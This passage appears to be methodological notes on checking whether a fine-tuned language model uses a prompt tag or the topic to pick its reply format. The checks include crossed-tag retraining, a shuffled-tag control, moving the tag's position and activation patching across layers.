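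Retraining can check the explanation. The researcher starts again from the same base model and includes every training question twice, once with each tag, and each time with a reply in the format the tag requires, so that topic no longer predicts format. The number of training steps should stay the same, and several runs with different seeds would show how much the results vary. If the correlation in the first dataset caused the problem, changing the tag in new crossed prompts should now alter the format far more than 9% of the time, and changing the topic should alter it far less than 78% of the time.

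Success would show that the model can learn to use the tag when the topic doesn't help, but not that the first model ignored the tag. To check whether it did, the researcher can train another model on the original questions and replies with the tags shuffled at random. If this model also changes format in about 9% of tag swaps, the first model had learned nothing from the pairing of tags and formats. If its rate falls to 2%, the first model had learned to use the tag a little.

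The retest should also move the tag to different places in the prompt, since models that learned to tell roles apart have turned out to rely on position. If the retrained model passes, the researcher can repeat the patching test, this time over a range of layers. Patching in the other tag's state should now change the format much more often than patching in random vectors does.
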